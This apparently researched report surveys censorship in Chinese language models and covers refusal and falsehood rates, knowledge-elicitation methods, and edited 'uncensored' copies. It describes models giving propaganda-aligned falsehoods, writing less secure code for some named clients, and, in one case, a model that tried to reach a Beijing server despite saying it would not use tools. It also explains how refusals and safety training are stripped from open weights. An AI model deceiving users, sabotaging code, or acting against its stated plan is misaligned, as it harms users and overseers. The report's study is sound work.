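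When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals.

Inaccuracy distinguishes the two groups of models much less clearly than refusals do. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key parts of the correct one. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at 8.3%, were no worse than the GPT models.

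Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap in refusal rates between Chinese and non-Chinese models on the 30 least sensitive of their questions. This suggests that the Chinese models refuse more often because of political content, rather than because they are less capable or serve a different market, although the study cannot prove that regulation produced the refusals. The ChatGLM version they tested refused least of the four Chinese models. This could be because it came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, but its academic origins could equally explain the difference.

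*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) summarises two audits of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Naseh and colleagues (2025) found that most of the model's refusals were political and unrelated to safety. Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that, on sensitive topics, the model systematically dropped or rewrote parts of its reasoning before giving the final answer. If the reasoning contains a fact that the answer omits, the model must have learned that fact.

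### Refusal, evasion and false statement

Evasion falls between refusal and falsehood. The end user gets a fluent answer that omits the main point. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and wrote that the government manages the internet according to law. Evasion also affects harmless requests. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, asked GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Both gave a stock reply about the government's efforts to preserve traditional culture and named no programmes.

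Pan and Xu also found false statements. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. They note that such an answer may come from censorship or from guessing when a model has little information about the subject.

A test for one of these failures can miss the others. SpeechMap, an open project, measures how readily models help with controversial speech. After xAI rewrote the system prompt for Grok 4 Fast, the model's score rose from about 78% to 94% with reasoning and 98% without. A prompt can therefore remove most refusals in some models, but the score does not measure whether the resulting text is true. A low score is not evidence of state censorship either, since OpenAI and Anthropic ranked 16th and 18th of the 19 developers on SpeechMap's index.

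### Differences between languages

Every model that Pan and Xu tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. SpeechMap's developer, who uses the name xlr8harder, ran a related test with 50 requests critical of the Chinese government, such as one for an essay on censorship under the Great Firewall. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* describes the test, and All Global News' *AI Responses to China Vary by Language*, a second-hand account, reports that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B complied with most requests in English but only about half in Chinese. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an American model, also complied less often in Chinese.

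The pattern has exceptions, so a deployer cannot assume that the English answers are the least censored. In Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem*, China Media Project asked Qwen whether negative foreign opinion of China was a national security risk. The Chinese and Danish answers discussed the government's management of public opinion more openly than the English one, though this was only one question.

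Training text probably explains part of the language effect. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in *Nature*, found that commercial models answered questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026) reports this pattern for GPT-4o and Claude Opus. American models are therefore an imperfect standard for judging Chinese ones.

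### Filters that stay with the service

Chinese chat services also censor through filters that are separate from the model and do not come with the downloaded weights. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes how these filters check what the user types and what the model writes. Slides on that research from the Censored Planet Lab show services returning error codes or suggesting a change of subject when a filter is triggered.

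Takshashila Institution's *Where Censorship Lives On Chinese Open Weight AI Models* (2026) compares GLM 5.2's answers to politically sensitive questions on its developer's own chat service and on a host outside China. The answers differed starkly, so tests of a developer's app can overstate the censorship that a deployer would inherit.

Deployers who download a model's weights also get the behaviour trained into them. According to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), which draws on SpeechMap data, DeepSeek's V3-0324 was more evasive than the original V3, and R1-0528 was the company's most tightly controlled version at the time. Upgrading to a newer model can therefore make the problem worse. Further training for another purpose does not necessarily remove the behaviour either. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes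 a Ugandan chatbot, built by fine-tuning Qwen-3 for a local language, that repeated Beijing's preferred narratives about China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government.

### Measuring what a model knows but leaves out

To test whether a technique can recover hidden knowledge, researchers have to know that the model has it. One approach is to plant a secret. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tried to extract secrets from three families of models trained to keep them. But a secret planted by narrow training may be unusually easy to find. Casademunt and colleagues instead used Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which Alibaba had already trained to avoid certain subjects.

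The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including Tiananmen Square, Falun Gong, Xinjiang and Hong Kong. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and another model scored each answer 0 if it was false, 50 if it was a refusal and 100 if it was correct. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, limiting the number from any one topic. They used 10 to tune their techniques and 90 for the final test.

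Because a refusal scored 50, this rule favoured questions that drew false answers over ones that drew refusals. A question the model answered falsely four times and correctly once would average 20 and rank ahead of a question it refused all five times, which would average 50.

Casademunt and colleagues wanted questions that the model sometimes answered correctly, since a correct answer shows that it has the information. They also wanted to study how to replace false answers with true ones. They expected that removing refusals would have solved most of the problem if the model had refused every question. However, the selection rule does not guarantee that the model ever answers a selected question correctly. A question with five false answers averages zero and ranks first, even if the model never learned the facts.

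The researchers produced the reference facts by having GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times. A second model split the answers into individual claims, and software merged near-duplicates. The researchers kept claims that appeared at least three times and that a third model judged correct. This left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For a question about why Liu Xiaobo was detained in 2008, one fact was that he had helped draft Charter 08, which called for democratic freedoms in China.

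Some items are harder to verify. The claim that the lack of a transparent investigation into police action at a Hong Kong metro station further entrenched public suspicion is partly an interpretation. Because American models supplied and checked the facts, the test measures agreement with their account, which is a better standard for names and dates than for claims about public opinion.

Each Qwen model then answered every test question ten times, and Gemini 3 Flash compared the answers with the reference facts. The researchers counted how many facts each answer mentioned and how many answers contradicted at least one. They also pooled the ten answers to each question and counted a fact as recovered if more answers stated it than contradicted it. For example, if two answers state that Liu helped to draft Charter 08, one denies it and seven leave it out, the fact counts as recovered, even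 though an end user who asks once has only a 20% chance of seeing it.

### Five ways to recover the facts

Casademunt and colleagues compared several kinds of intervention:

- **Honesty instruction.** A system prompt tells the model to be truthful and complete.
- **Examples in the context.** Before the sensitive question, the prompt contains 16 unrelated factual questions with correct answers that the same model wrote earlier.
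- **Plain text completion.** The software removes the formatting that marks the turns of a conversation, so the model continues a document instead of replying as an assistant. Developers probably train censorship mainly into the assistant's replies, so less of it may apply.
- **Activation steering.** The vector is the difference of means between activations recorded after instructions to be accurate and after instructions to be inaccurate. The statements that follow the two instructions are identical.
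- **Honesty fine-tuning.** This is a weight edit, not an inference-time method. The training examples are conversations in which a user asks whether the assistant's last answer was honest and the assistant replies truthfully. None of them concerns the censored topics.

The table gives the results. GPT-4.1-mini, tested in the same way, stated 97.8% of the facts over ten answers and contradicted at least one fact in 3.9% of its answers.

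| Technique | Facts recovered over ten answers, 32B model | Facts recovered over ten answers, 8B model | Answers containing a falsehood, 32B model | Answers containing a falsehood, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 26.5% | 36.6% | 45.4% |
| Honesty instruction | 76.1% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 36.2% |
| Examples in the context | 85.9% | 49.7% | 20.7% | 48.4% |
| Plain text completion | 85.1% | 60.9% | 16.9% | 29.4% |
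| Activation steering | 84.9% | 39.5% | 24.8% | 46.4% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3% | 73.2% | 32.9% | 37.0% |

In the larger model, three inference-time techniques recovered about 85% of the facts, more than fine-tuning did. In the smaller model, fine-tuning worked best by a wide margin, raising the share of facts recovered from about 26% to 73%. The average share of the facts in a single answer also rose from 14% to 52%, but more than a third of the answers still contained a falsehood.

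The honesty instruction did little. It appears to have reduced falsehoods in the smaller model, but the share of refusals also rose from 18% to 35%. If refusals count as containing no falsehood, the share of the model's actual answers that contained one barely changed, from about 55% before the instruction to 56% afterwards.

Removing a model's refusals can lead it to state more falsehoods. A copy of the smaller model edited in this way refused less than 1% of the time, but 58% of its answers included a falsehood, up from 45%.

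### Why the techniques work

Steering performed almost as well as the best methods in the larger model. In the smaller model, it recovered some extra facts, but the share of answers containing a falsehood did not fall. Steering also made the smaller model refuse about half as often, so some of the new facts came with new errors. Casademunt and colleagues tried only two strengths and two layers for each model, because stronger steering noticeably damaged the text. They chose between these settings using 10 questions, so better settings may exist.

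They also tried a second vector, built from a single pair of replies, one in which an assistant admitted having deceptive instructions and one in which it denied having them. On the practice questions, this vector raised the overall honesty score by a similar amount but did not reduce falsehoods.

Honesty improved with the examples, but it also improved when the researchers filled the context with random conversations unrelated to truthfulness. The researchers suggest that the effect of censorship training may weaken in long conversations, since much of that training may have used single questions. In the larger model, however, the benefit peaked at 16 examples and declined at 32. A deployer who measures censorship with isolated questions may therefore get different results from users who have been talking to the chatbot for some time.

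Fine-tuning may also work partly by disturbing the censorship training. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction-following examples from Alpaca, a public dataset, made the models more truthful, even though no one designed the examples to teach honesty. When DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote the answers to the same questions, most or all of the benefit disappeared. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the original answers may have conveyed non-Chinese values. This explanation does not fit the honesty examples in the table, which Qwen3-32B itself generated.

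Plain text completion is awkward to use in a chatbot. It produced long passages that could include false claims, presented as what a censored model would say. It is more useful for finding out what a model knows. Putting examples in the context suits a deployed chatbot better, although it adds 16 questions and answers to every request.

The comparison covers only sensitive questions about China, so it does not show whether the techniques affect reasoning or coding, or whether the models still refuse dangerous requests. The questions were in English, so the results may not hold for users who write in Chinese.

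### Three larger models

Casademunt and colleagues tested the two best prompt-based methods on DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. All three are far larger than the first two models but were no less censored. Without intervention, 38% to 44% of their answers contained a falsehood, and 16% to 20% were refusals.

With examples in the context, the share of facts recovered over ten answers rose from 26% to 92% in DeepSeek, from 41% to 87% in MiniMax and from 40% to 67% in Qwen. Plain text completion raised it to 87% in DeepSeek, 92% in MiniMax and 81% in Qwen. DeepSeek's written reasoning often mentioned the earlier factual questions, which suggests that those questions influenced how it treated the sensitive one.

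Falsehoods became less common but did not disappear. With examples in the context, 13% of DeepSeek's answers, 18% of MiniMax's and 31% of Qwen's still contained them. DeepSeek's rate was lowest with plain text completion, at 5.6%, close to GPT-4.1-mini's. The researchers did not try steering or fine-tuning because the models were too large.

### What recovery shows

None of the techniques supplied information about the sensitive topics, so the facts must already have been in the models. Correction at inference time depends on this. The finding covers well-known aspects of 12 well-known topics, which is what the question-writing model had been told to choose. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have removed much information about protests from Chinese text, so facts about less famous events may be missing from a model's training data. A deployer would then have to add documents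 to the prompt.

It is less certain that the models were lying, in the sense of stating something they represent as false. A model trained on both Chinese state media and foreign reporting might learn two accounts of the same event and produce whichever fits the context. If so, plain text completion could work by making the foreign account more likely, without exposing anything the model was hiding. A deployer can use the technique in either case, but researchers who treat these models as natural examples of dishonesty need to rule this explanation out.

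Recovery also does not help users tell which answers to distrust. With the best prompt-based chat method, about one in five of Qwen3-32B's answers still contradicted a known fact, and a user who does not already know the history has no obvious way to identify them. Asking again is not a reliable remedy. Across ten answers, the unmodified larger model contradicted 22% of the facts more often than it stated them, and the unmodified smaller model did so for 44%.

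### Asking the model to check its own answers

The models could often detect their own false answers. Casademunt and colleagues showed each model one of its earlier answers as though another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. They measured performance by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of false answers flagged + share of true answers not flagged) / 2

Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of its false answers and wrongly flagged 8.3% of its true ones, so its balanced accuracy was (80.9 + 91.7) / 2 = 86.3%. Guessing would give 50%, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 91.8% on the same answers. The smaller Qwen model flagged 95.5% of its false answers but also 29% of its true ones, for a balanced accuracy of 83.2%.

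Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy fell to 75.3% when the researchers changed the wording to ask directly whether the model's last response had been inaccurate or biased. The smaller model scored 34.4%, worse than guessing, because it answered yes for 52% of its true responses and only 21% of its false ones. Asking a chatbot whether its last answer was true can therefore mislead the user.

Training a small classifier on the model's activations takes less compute. Casademunt and colleagues trained theirs on true statements, each preceded by an instruction to be either accurate or inaccurate, with no examples about China. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 82.7% in the smaller model but 71.3% in the larger one, where it wrongly flagged 43% of true answers. Its partial success on censored topics is some evidence that the models represent whether their statements are true.

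These scores probably overstate how well the checks would work in practice. The researchers excluded answers that mixed true and false information, because even people might disagree about how to label them. Deployed models will produce many such answers.

False alarms would also be a problem where falsehoods are rare. If a chatbot gave 10,000 answers, 100 of them false, and Qwen3-32B's error rates applied, the check would flag 81 false answers and about 820 true ones, so only 9% of the warnings would be correct. A deployer could limit the check to sensitive subjects, but would have to know which subjects those are. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

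## Edited copies of Chinese models that claim to remove the bias

A deployer can download a copy of a censored model with weights that someone else has already edited, instead of correcting the original with prompts or steering vectors. Companies that publish such copies report that refusals and propaganda almost disappear. But in one well-known copy, censorship came back when the publisher compressed the weights. The usual tests consist of political questions, so they would miss other defaults, such as writing less secure code for some clients.

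### Perplexity's R1 1776

In 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with further training intended to remove Chinese government censorship. According to eWeek's *Perplexity 1776 Model Fixes DeepSeek-R1's "Refusal to Respond to Sensitive Topics"*, experts identified about 300 sensitive topics, and Perplexity collected prompts that drew censored answers and trained the model to respond more openly. When asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, DeepSeek-R1 made no forecast and restated China's claim to Taiwan, while R1 1776 analysed the financial risks, including possible Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

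Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the description published with the model's weights, reports a test on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged whether the answers evaded the question or sanitised the facts. Perplexity calls the model "unbiased, accurate, and factual" and says it reasons as well as the original.

A fixed list of questions finds only the censorship its writers expect, so *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) has models list their own forbidden topics. Its software writes the opening of the model's reasoning, such as a claim to remember the full list, and lets the model continue. The model then writes six requests about each new topic and tries to answer them. If it refuses at least half, the topic counts as forbidden and becomes a starting point for further lists.

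Rager and colleagues checked the method on Tulu-3-8B, whose safety training data is public. The method found 83% of the topics in that data, only slightly more than the 77% they found by asking the model directly. With the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, however, the method found many topics sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party that direct questions failed to reveal.

They then audited two versions of the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776, one storing each weight in 16 bits and the other in 8 bits to save memory. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the 16-bit version did not. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit version apologised and declined without reasoning about the question, while the 16-bit version described the protests and the crackdown.

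Perplexity's paying customers had the same problem. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the company had evaluated the 16-bit version during development but ran the 8-bit version in its API. Perplexity had fixed the fault by 8 April 2025.

### How compression can undo an edit

Storing weights in fewer bits is called quantisation. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 70 gigabytes at 8 bits, so many deployers quantise models to fit them on cheaper hardware. In its simplest form, quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a fixed step:

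w′ = s × round(w / s)

Here w is the original weight, s is the step and w′ is the stored value. Suppose s is 0.01 and an edit moves a weight from 0.302 to 0.304. Both values round to 0.30, so this part of the edit disappears. Another weight might move from 0.304 to 0.306, which rounds to 0.31, so quantisation enlarges the change from 0.002 to 0.01. Across billions of weights, these errors partly cancel. Rounding could therefore weaken an edit, but it doesn't always. Rager and colleagues did not establish why the censorship returned in this case.

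A deployer has to test the exact file it will run. Hugging Face lists 12 quantised versions of R1 1776, and Perplexity's tests of the full-precision model are weak evidence of how those versions behave. The full-precision audit is also limited because it checked for refusals but not for false answers.

### Copies released in 2026

Hirundo, an Israeli cybersecurity startup, announced a "Westernized" version of Qwen in October 2026. Its chief executive, Ben Luria, told CBS News that 89.8% of the original model's answers to sensitive political prompts contained censorship, propaganda-aligned framing or political bias, compared with 2.8% after the edit. The test used 500 prompts on 15 topics. Hirundo says it edits the weights because models often ignore instructions to be unbiased.

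Nous Research, a Texas-based AI lab, retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and released the result as Arete-27B. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors* reports that, in the lab's own evaluation, the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%, about the same as in the Western models the lab tested.

The original Qwen models scored 89.8% in one test and 22% in the other, and the difference probably has more to do with the questions than with the models. Hirundo's figure covers sensitive political prompts. A report by the Russian technology site iXBT, *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда*, lists the seven categories in Nous Research's 803 prompts: free speech, ideology, free markets, education, data protection, democracy and the environment. A model that gave censored answers to 90% of questions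 about Chinese politics, and to no others, would score 90% on a test made up entirely of such questions but 22.5% on a test in which they made up a quarter.

Factual accuracy improved much less than the propaganda figure did. Arete-27B scored 2.98 on a five-point scale, up from 2.32, according to the iXBT report. An answer can avoid repeating the party's account and still be vague, incomplete or wrong.

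Each set of figures comes from the company that made the edit, chose the questions and reported the score. Hirundo also markets its technique to businesses. Hirundo (2025) claimed in a January press release to have cut bias in a small DeepSeek model by up to 76% without loss of performance. A common set of questions that none of these companies wrote, such as the 145 that Pan and Xu used, would make the claims easier to compare.

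In 2025 the Spanish company Multiverse Computing released a copy of DeepSeek-R1 that was 55% smaller. Futurism's *Researchers Hack DeepSeek to Speak Freely About Tiananmen Square* explains that the company's compression method removes parameters that contribute little to overall performance and can also remove specific learned behaviours, such as censorship. Compressing R1 1776 had the opposite effect. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) announces two newer copies and says that the company removed the weights responsible for the restrictions but kept refusals on harmful topics.

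All four companies say their edits fully or almost fully preserved the model's abilities. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), a paper on demographic bias, gives some reason for caution. It reports that recent methods of removing bias by changing a model's parameters significantly reduce the coherence of its text and its accuracy on tasks.

### How deep the censorship goes

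Nous Research used only about 52.8 million tokens of training text, in two passes. The lab concludes that developers add the bias late in training and only superficially, so a small amount of well-chosen training removes it "without disturbing anything underneath". Experiments by Casademunt and colleagues fit this conclusion for well-known facts, since adding unrelated text to the prompt was enough to recover most of them.

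A slant learned from the pretraining text may be harder to remove. Futurism notes that Chinese censorship may already have affected much of the data used to train these models. Tam (2026) argues in *The Neutral Mask* that training on human preferences aligns a model only superficially and leaves its partisan structure intact. The same could be true of an edit made by further training, since it also happens after pretraining and uses little text. Censorship returned in the 8-bit version of R1 1776, which shows that an edit can hide a behaviour without erasing it.

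### Edited copies compared with inference-time correction

The companies report failure rates of 1% to 3% for their edited copies, compared with about 20% for the best prompt-based chat method that Casademunt and colleagues tested on Qwen3-32B. These rates are not directly comparable, because Casademunt and colleagues used especially difficult questions and counted falsehoods, whether or not they were propaganda.

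In the same experiments, a steering vector reduced Qwen3-32B's falsehoods more than honesty fine-tuning did, so editing the weights is not always the stronger method. The fine-tuning deliberately avoided the censored topics, while Perplexity trained on them directly. Direct training probably works better on the topics it covers, but it also makes a test on those topics easier to pass. A deployer needs to know how the edited copy answers questions on topics the editor left out.

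FriendliAI's *Bubba Qwen3.6 27B LoRA 3ep*, a hobbyist's project, offers a small comparison on Qwen3.6-27B. It separates questions that name a censored event from neutral ones, such as what happened in Beijing during June 1989. The hardest item was a neutral question in Chinese about 4 June. On that question, fine-tuned versions scored 0.40 after one pass through the training data and 0.60 after three, while a version with a steering vector scored 0.80. All the scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests five attempts each, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.80 may be a single answer.

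A deployer that uses an edited copy depends on the editor's choices and should keep the original weights to compare the two models on its own tasks.

### Code that changes with the named client

Testing a model with political questions reveals only the defaults that the testers thought to ask about. Several companies have tested whether Chinese models write less secure code when the prompt mentions a client or subject that the Chinese government might regard as hostile. The table shows their main results.

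| Study | Model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder | US defence contractor and Chinese defence contractor | 70% and 59% of applications had vulnerabilities |
| Booz Allen | Qwen3-Coder | US government agency and generic user | About 130% more vulnerabilities for the agency |
| CrowdStrike | DeepSeek-R1 | Politically sensitive prompts and neutral prompts | Up to 50% more likely to be vulnerable, from a baseline of 19% |

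These percentages measure different things. Hirundo found a gap of 11 percentage points, a relative increase of about 19%. A relative increase of 50% in CrowdStrike's test would raise the share of vulnerable code from 19% to about 28%. Booz Allen counted vulnerabilities, and one program can contain many.

Hirundo's result appears in another iXBT report, *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026). Both clients were defence contractors, so the comparison varies the client's country but not its line of business. How much the 11-point gap means depends on the number of applications. Chance alone could plausibly produce a gap that size with 100 applications per client, but would be unlikely to with 400.

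The gap in vulnerability rates between the two clients disappeared after Hirundo changed the model's parameters, which suggests that the difference came from something in the weights. Equal rates don't show that the code is secure, because the gap would close whether vulnerabilities affected 59% of applications for both clients or 70%. A deployer would need to see both rates after the edit.

Booz Allen (2026), an American consultancy, tested four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to its technical appendix, it kept the coding task and the short system prompt the same and changed only the phrase describing the client. Each of the 27 phrases combined a type of organisation, such as a federal agency or a power-grid operator, with a country or allegiance.

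Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) describes a test in which five models built an internal administration console for either a generic user or a US government agency. Qwen3-Coder's code had far more vulnerabilities in the agency version, MiniMax and DeepSeek showed smaller increases, and Claude's code became more secure. Kimi, also a Chinese model, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five, so a model's country of origin does not reliably predict how secure its code will be.

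The comparison with a generic user changes both the country and the kind of organisation. A model might write a longer program for any government agency, with more features and therefore more places for flaws. Claude's improvement counts against this explanation, but Claude was the only American model in the test. The number of trials was also modest. Booz Allen ran more than 2,800 across five models, using 27 phrases in two languages, which is about ten per combination if they were spread evenly. The company calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment.

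The Chinese models also refused some coding tasks on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Average refusal rates ranged from 8% for DeepSeek to 80% for MiniMax, compared with 2% for Claude. MiniMax repeatedly declined to look for security flaws in code for a US weapons system. A programmer will notice a refusal but could miss the security flaws, which Booz Allen found were often in code that looked correct.

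In 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 by adding sensitive subjects to ordinary coding requests. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* notes that earlier researchers had mostly tried to provoke the model with harmful requests or overtly political questions. According to DQ Channels' *AI coding risks surface in new model behaviour*, CrowdStrike also tested two Western open models and a smaller Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The smaller model showed the same pattern as DeepSeek-R1, sometimes more strongly.

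### Why the code results do not show intent

None of these studies shows that a developer deliberately made its model write insecure programs for American clients. A model trained to avoid certain subjects might do worse work whenever they appear in the prompt, even if the task has nothing to do with politics. Booz Allen says its evidence does not establish backdoors or deliberately inserted flaws, and connects the pattern to censored training data and the methods developers use to steer the models' answers. In Hirundo's test, most of the applications Qwen3-Coder wrote for the Chinese contractor were also vulnerable, which suggests a general weakness in security as well as a difference between clients.

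A more recent case shows how an unexpected default can look deliberate. In October 2026, Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. The model tried to send a short placeholder text to a server in Beijing, although it had written in its reasoning that it would not use external tools. Cohere's test environment blocked the attempt. *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server*, in The Indian Express, reports that outside researchers thought training was a more likely cause than malice. If Alibaba's training exercises routinely involved storing files on its own cloud servers, the model could have learned to do so by default.

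Critics also objected to how Cohere investigated the cause. Its researchers typed the beginning of a network command and let the model complete it, and some completions contained addresses of Alibaba servers in China. This shows the model had learned the addresses, but not how often it would contact them unprompted.

Perplexity's 1,000 examples on sensitive topics could not have revealed either problem. A company that uses an edited copy for programming can adapt the hiring experiment's method. It would give the model the same coding tasks under the company's own name, a neutral name and a foreign competitor's name, run each version many times, and check all the code with the same security scanner. It would also restrict the model's network access, since no list of tests covers everything the model might do.

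### What a model learns from its teacher

Editors often use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. The student may inherit a slant that nobody intended to teach it.

The evidence conflicts on whether these copies remove the bias. CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, trained a student model for financial reasoning on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that CTGT then compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair contained one prompt about China and a similar one that did not mention it, and models from four American developers judged the answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused or softened its answers on sensitive subjects, but the student did not learn to do so. Asked about Uyghur detention camps, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered that there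 was no evidence of them, while the student answered that evidence showed the state had held people in "internment-type facilities".

CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not identify why the censorship failed to transfer. By contrast, *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* (Staunstrup, 2026) reports that a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers can inherit some of its silence on sensitive subjects. The audit by Rager and colleagues also suggests that censorship can transfer. Llama-3.3-70B answered requests on topics sensitive in China, but the version that DeepSeek had retrained for reasoning refused them. The training material may explain the difference, since a model trained only on another model's financial answers has few chances to learn how that model avoids discussing Tiananmen Square, but nobody has yet shown that this is the reason.

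According to iXBT, Nous Research first planned to use Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as the teacher model for Arete-27B, but rejected it because the model had already absorbed too many Chinese values. The lab instead chose Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab.

A teacher model from an American developer may still carry Chinese state influence. Osmonbekov reports that researchers found Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and three GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. This suggests that the models' training data included the material, although a model can reproduce a phrase without endorsing it.

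### Removing a slant or replacing it

An edit can remove a slant or replace it with the editor's own, depending on the kind of question. An edit that makes a copy acknowledge the 1989 killings in Beijing corrects a factual omission. But Nous Research's questions also covered free markets and the environment, which people in Western countries disagree about. Moving a model towards "Western values" on these subjects gives it one side of a dispute, or its teacher's position.

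Nous Research says openly that it trained Arete-27B "to reinforce Western values", and Luria describes Hirundo's aim as "realigning the model to Western standards". Perplexity's claim that R1 1776 is "unbiased" is harder to defend. In Perplexity's Nvidia example, the new answer is more useful to an investor than a statement about Chinese sovereignty, but it forecasts how China might behave, and the accuracy of that forecast depends on judgement as well as facts.

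An edit can also overcorrect. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* includes a safeguard against reversing a stereotype, as when a model that preferred men for engineering jobs comes to prefer women. A political edit could turn a model that avoids criticising China into one that accepts any accusation against it. A test that counts only pro-Beijing answers would record this as a complete success. Comparing the edited copy with Western models, as Nous Research did, would not reveal a slant that it shares with them.

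CTGT's paired prompts suggest a better test. A tester could ask about detention without trial in China and in the United States, or about censorship by both governments, and check whether the copy applies the same standard of evidence to each. The tester could also include false accusations against both countries and check whether the copy rejects them equally often. The tester could verify the answers to factual questions, and reviewers with different politics could judge the rest.

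The edited copy is itself an open-weight model, so anyone who downloads it can change it again. As Nous Research puts it, the values in any open model are "only ever one fine-tune away". Albergotti adds that if censorship is easy to strip out, so are developers' safety restrictions.

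## What happens to safety training when others modify a model

Anyone who has a model's weights can change its developer's defaults, including a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square or to help make a nerve agent. Removing safety refusals from open-weight models is quick and cheap, and deployers can also weaken them by accident while correcting something else, such as invented facts or badly formatted answers. A developer's most durable safeguard before release is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, because restoring missing knowledge is much harder than removing a refusal.

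### How common modified models are

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models modified to stop refusing requests, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story published by WXXI News. CBS News later counted more than 8,000. The CBS figure is the number of results for a search term, so it would miss copies labeled differently and might count the same model several times if someone uploaded it in several compressed sizes.

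There is much less evidence about how people use these models. They run on the user's own computer, where the developer cannot see the requests. NPR's examples are anecdotes. Several people on X said they had generated pornography with modified models. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and a member of a cybercrime forum wanted to use AI for scam calls. Modified models also have legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. These examples don't show how many people use modified models, what share of their requests are harmful, or how often an answer enables harm that the person could not have caused without it.

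Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR he was less worried about dangerous information than about some modified models cheerfully encouraging violent plans, which could influence someone with few other social connections.

### Measuring the side effects of steering

A deployer who only wants to correct a bias may also change the model's safety behaviour. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, call such side effects entanglement. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to reduce stereotyped answers on BBQ, agreement with toxic statements about demographic groups, answers unfaithful to a supplied text, and invented facts. They also suppressed refusals to test robustness. They then looked for changes across 18 datasets covering harmful requests, bias, hallucination, flattery, reasoning, honesty,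 morality and political views.

They used two measures:

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y), over the datasets for the intended change

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)²), over all the other datasets

Here y is the score before steering and y′ is the score afterwards, both from 0 to 1. If accuracy on a bias test rises from 0.80 to 0.83, steering has gained 0.03 of a possible 0.20, so its effectiveness is 15%. If three other scores change by +10, −10 and +2 points, their average change is less than 1 point, but the entanglement is 8.2 points, because squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling.

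Bias steering was less than 20% effective, partly because the models already scored well. Side effects were largest in social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and in moral and political judgements. Entanglement in these areas exceeded 10 points in Llama and was about 5 points in the other two models. It stayed below 2 points on reasoning tests, so a deployer who checked only general ability would have missed most of the change.

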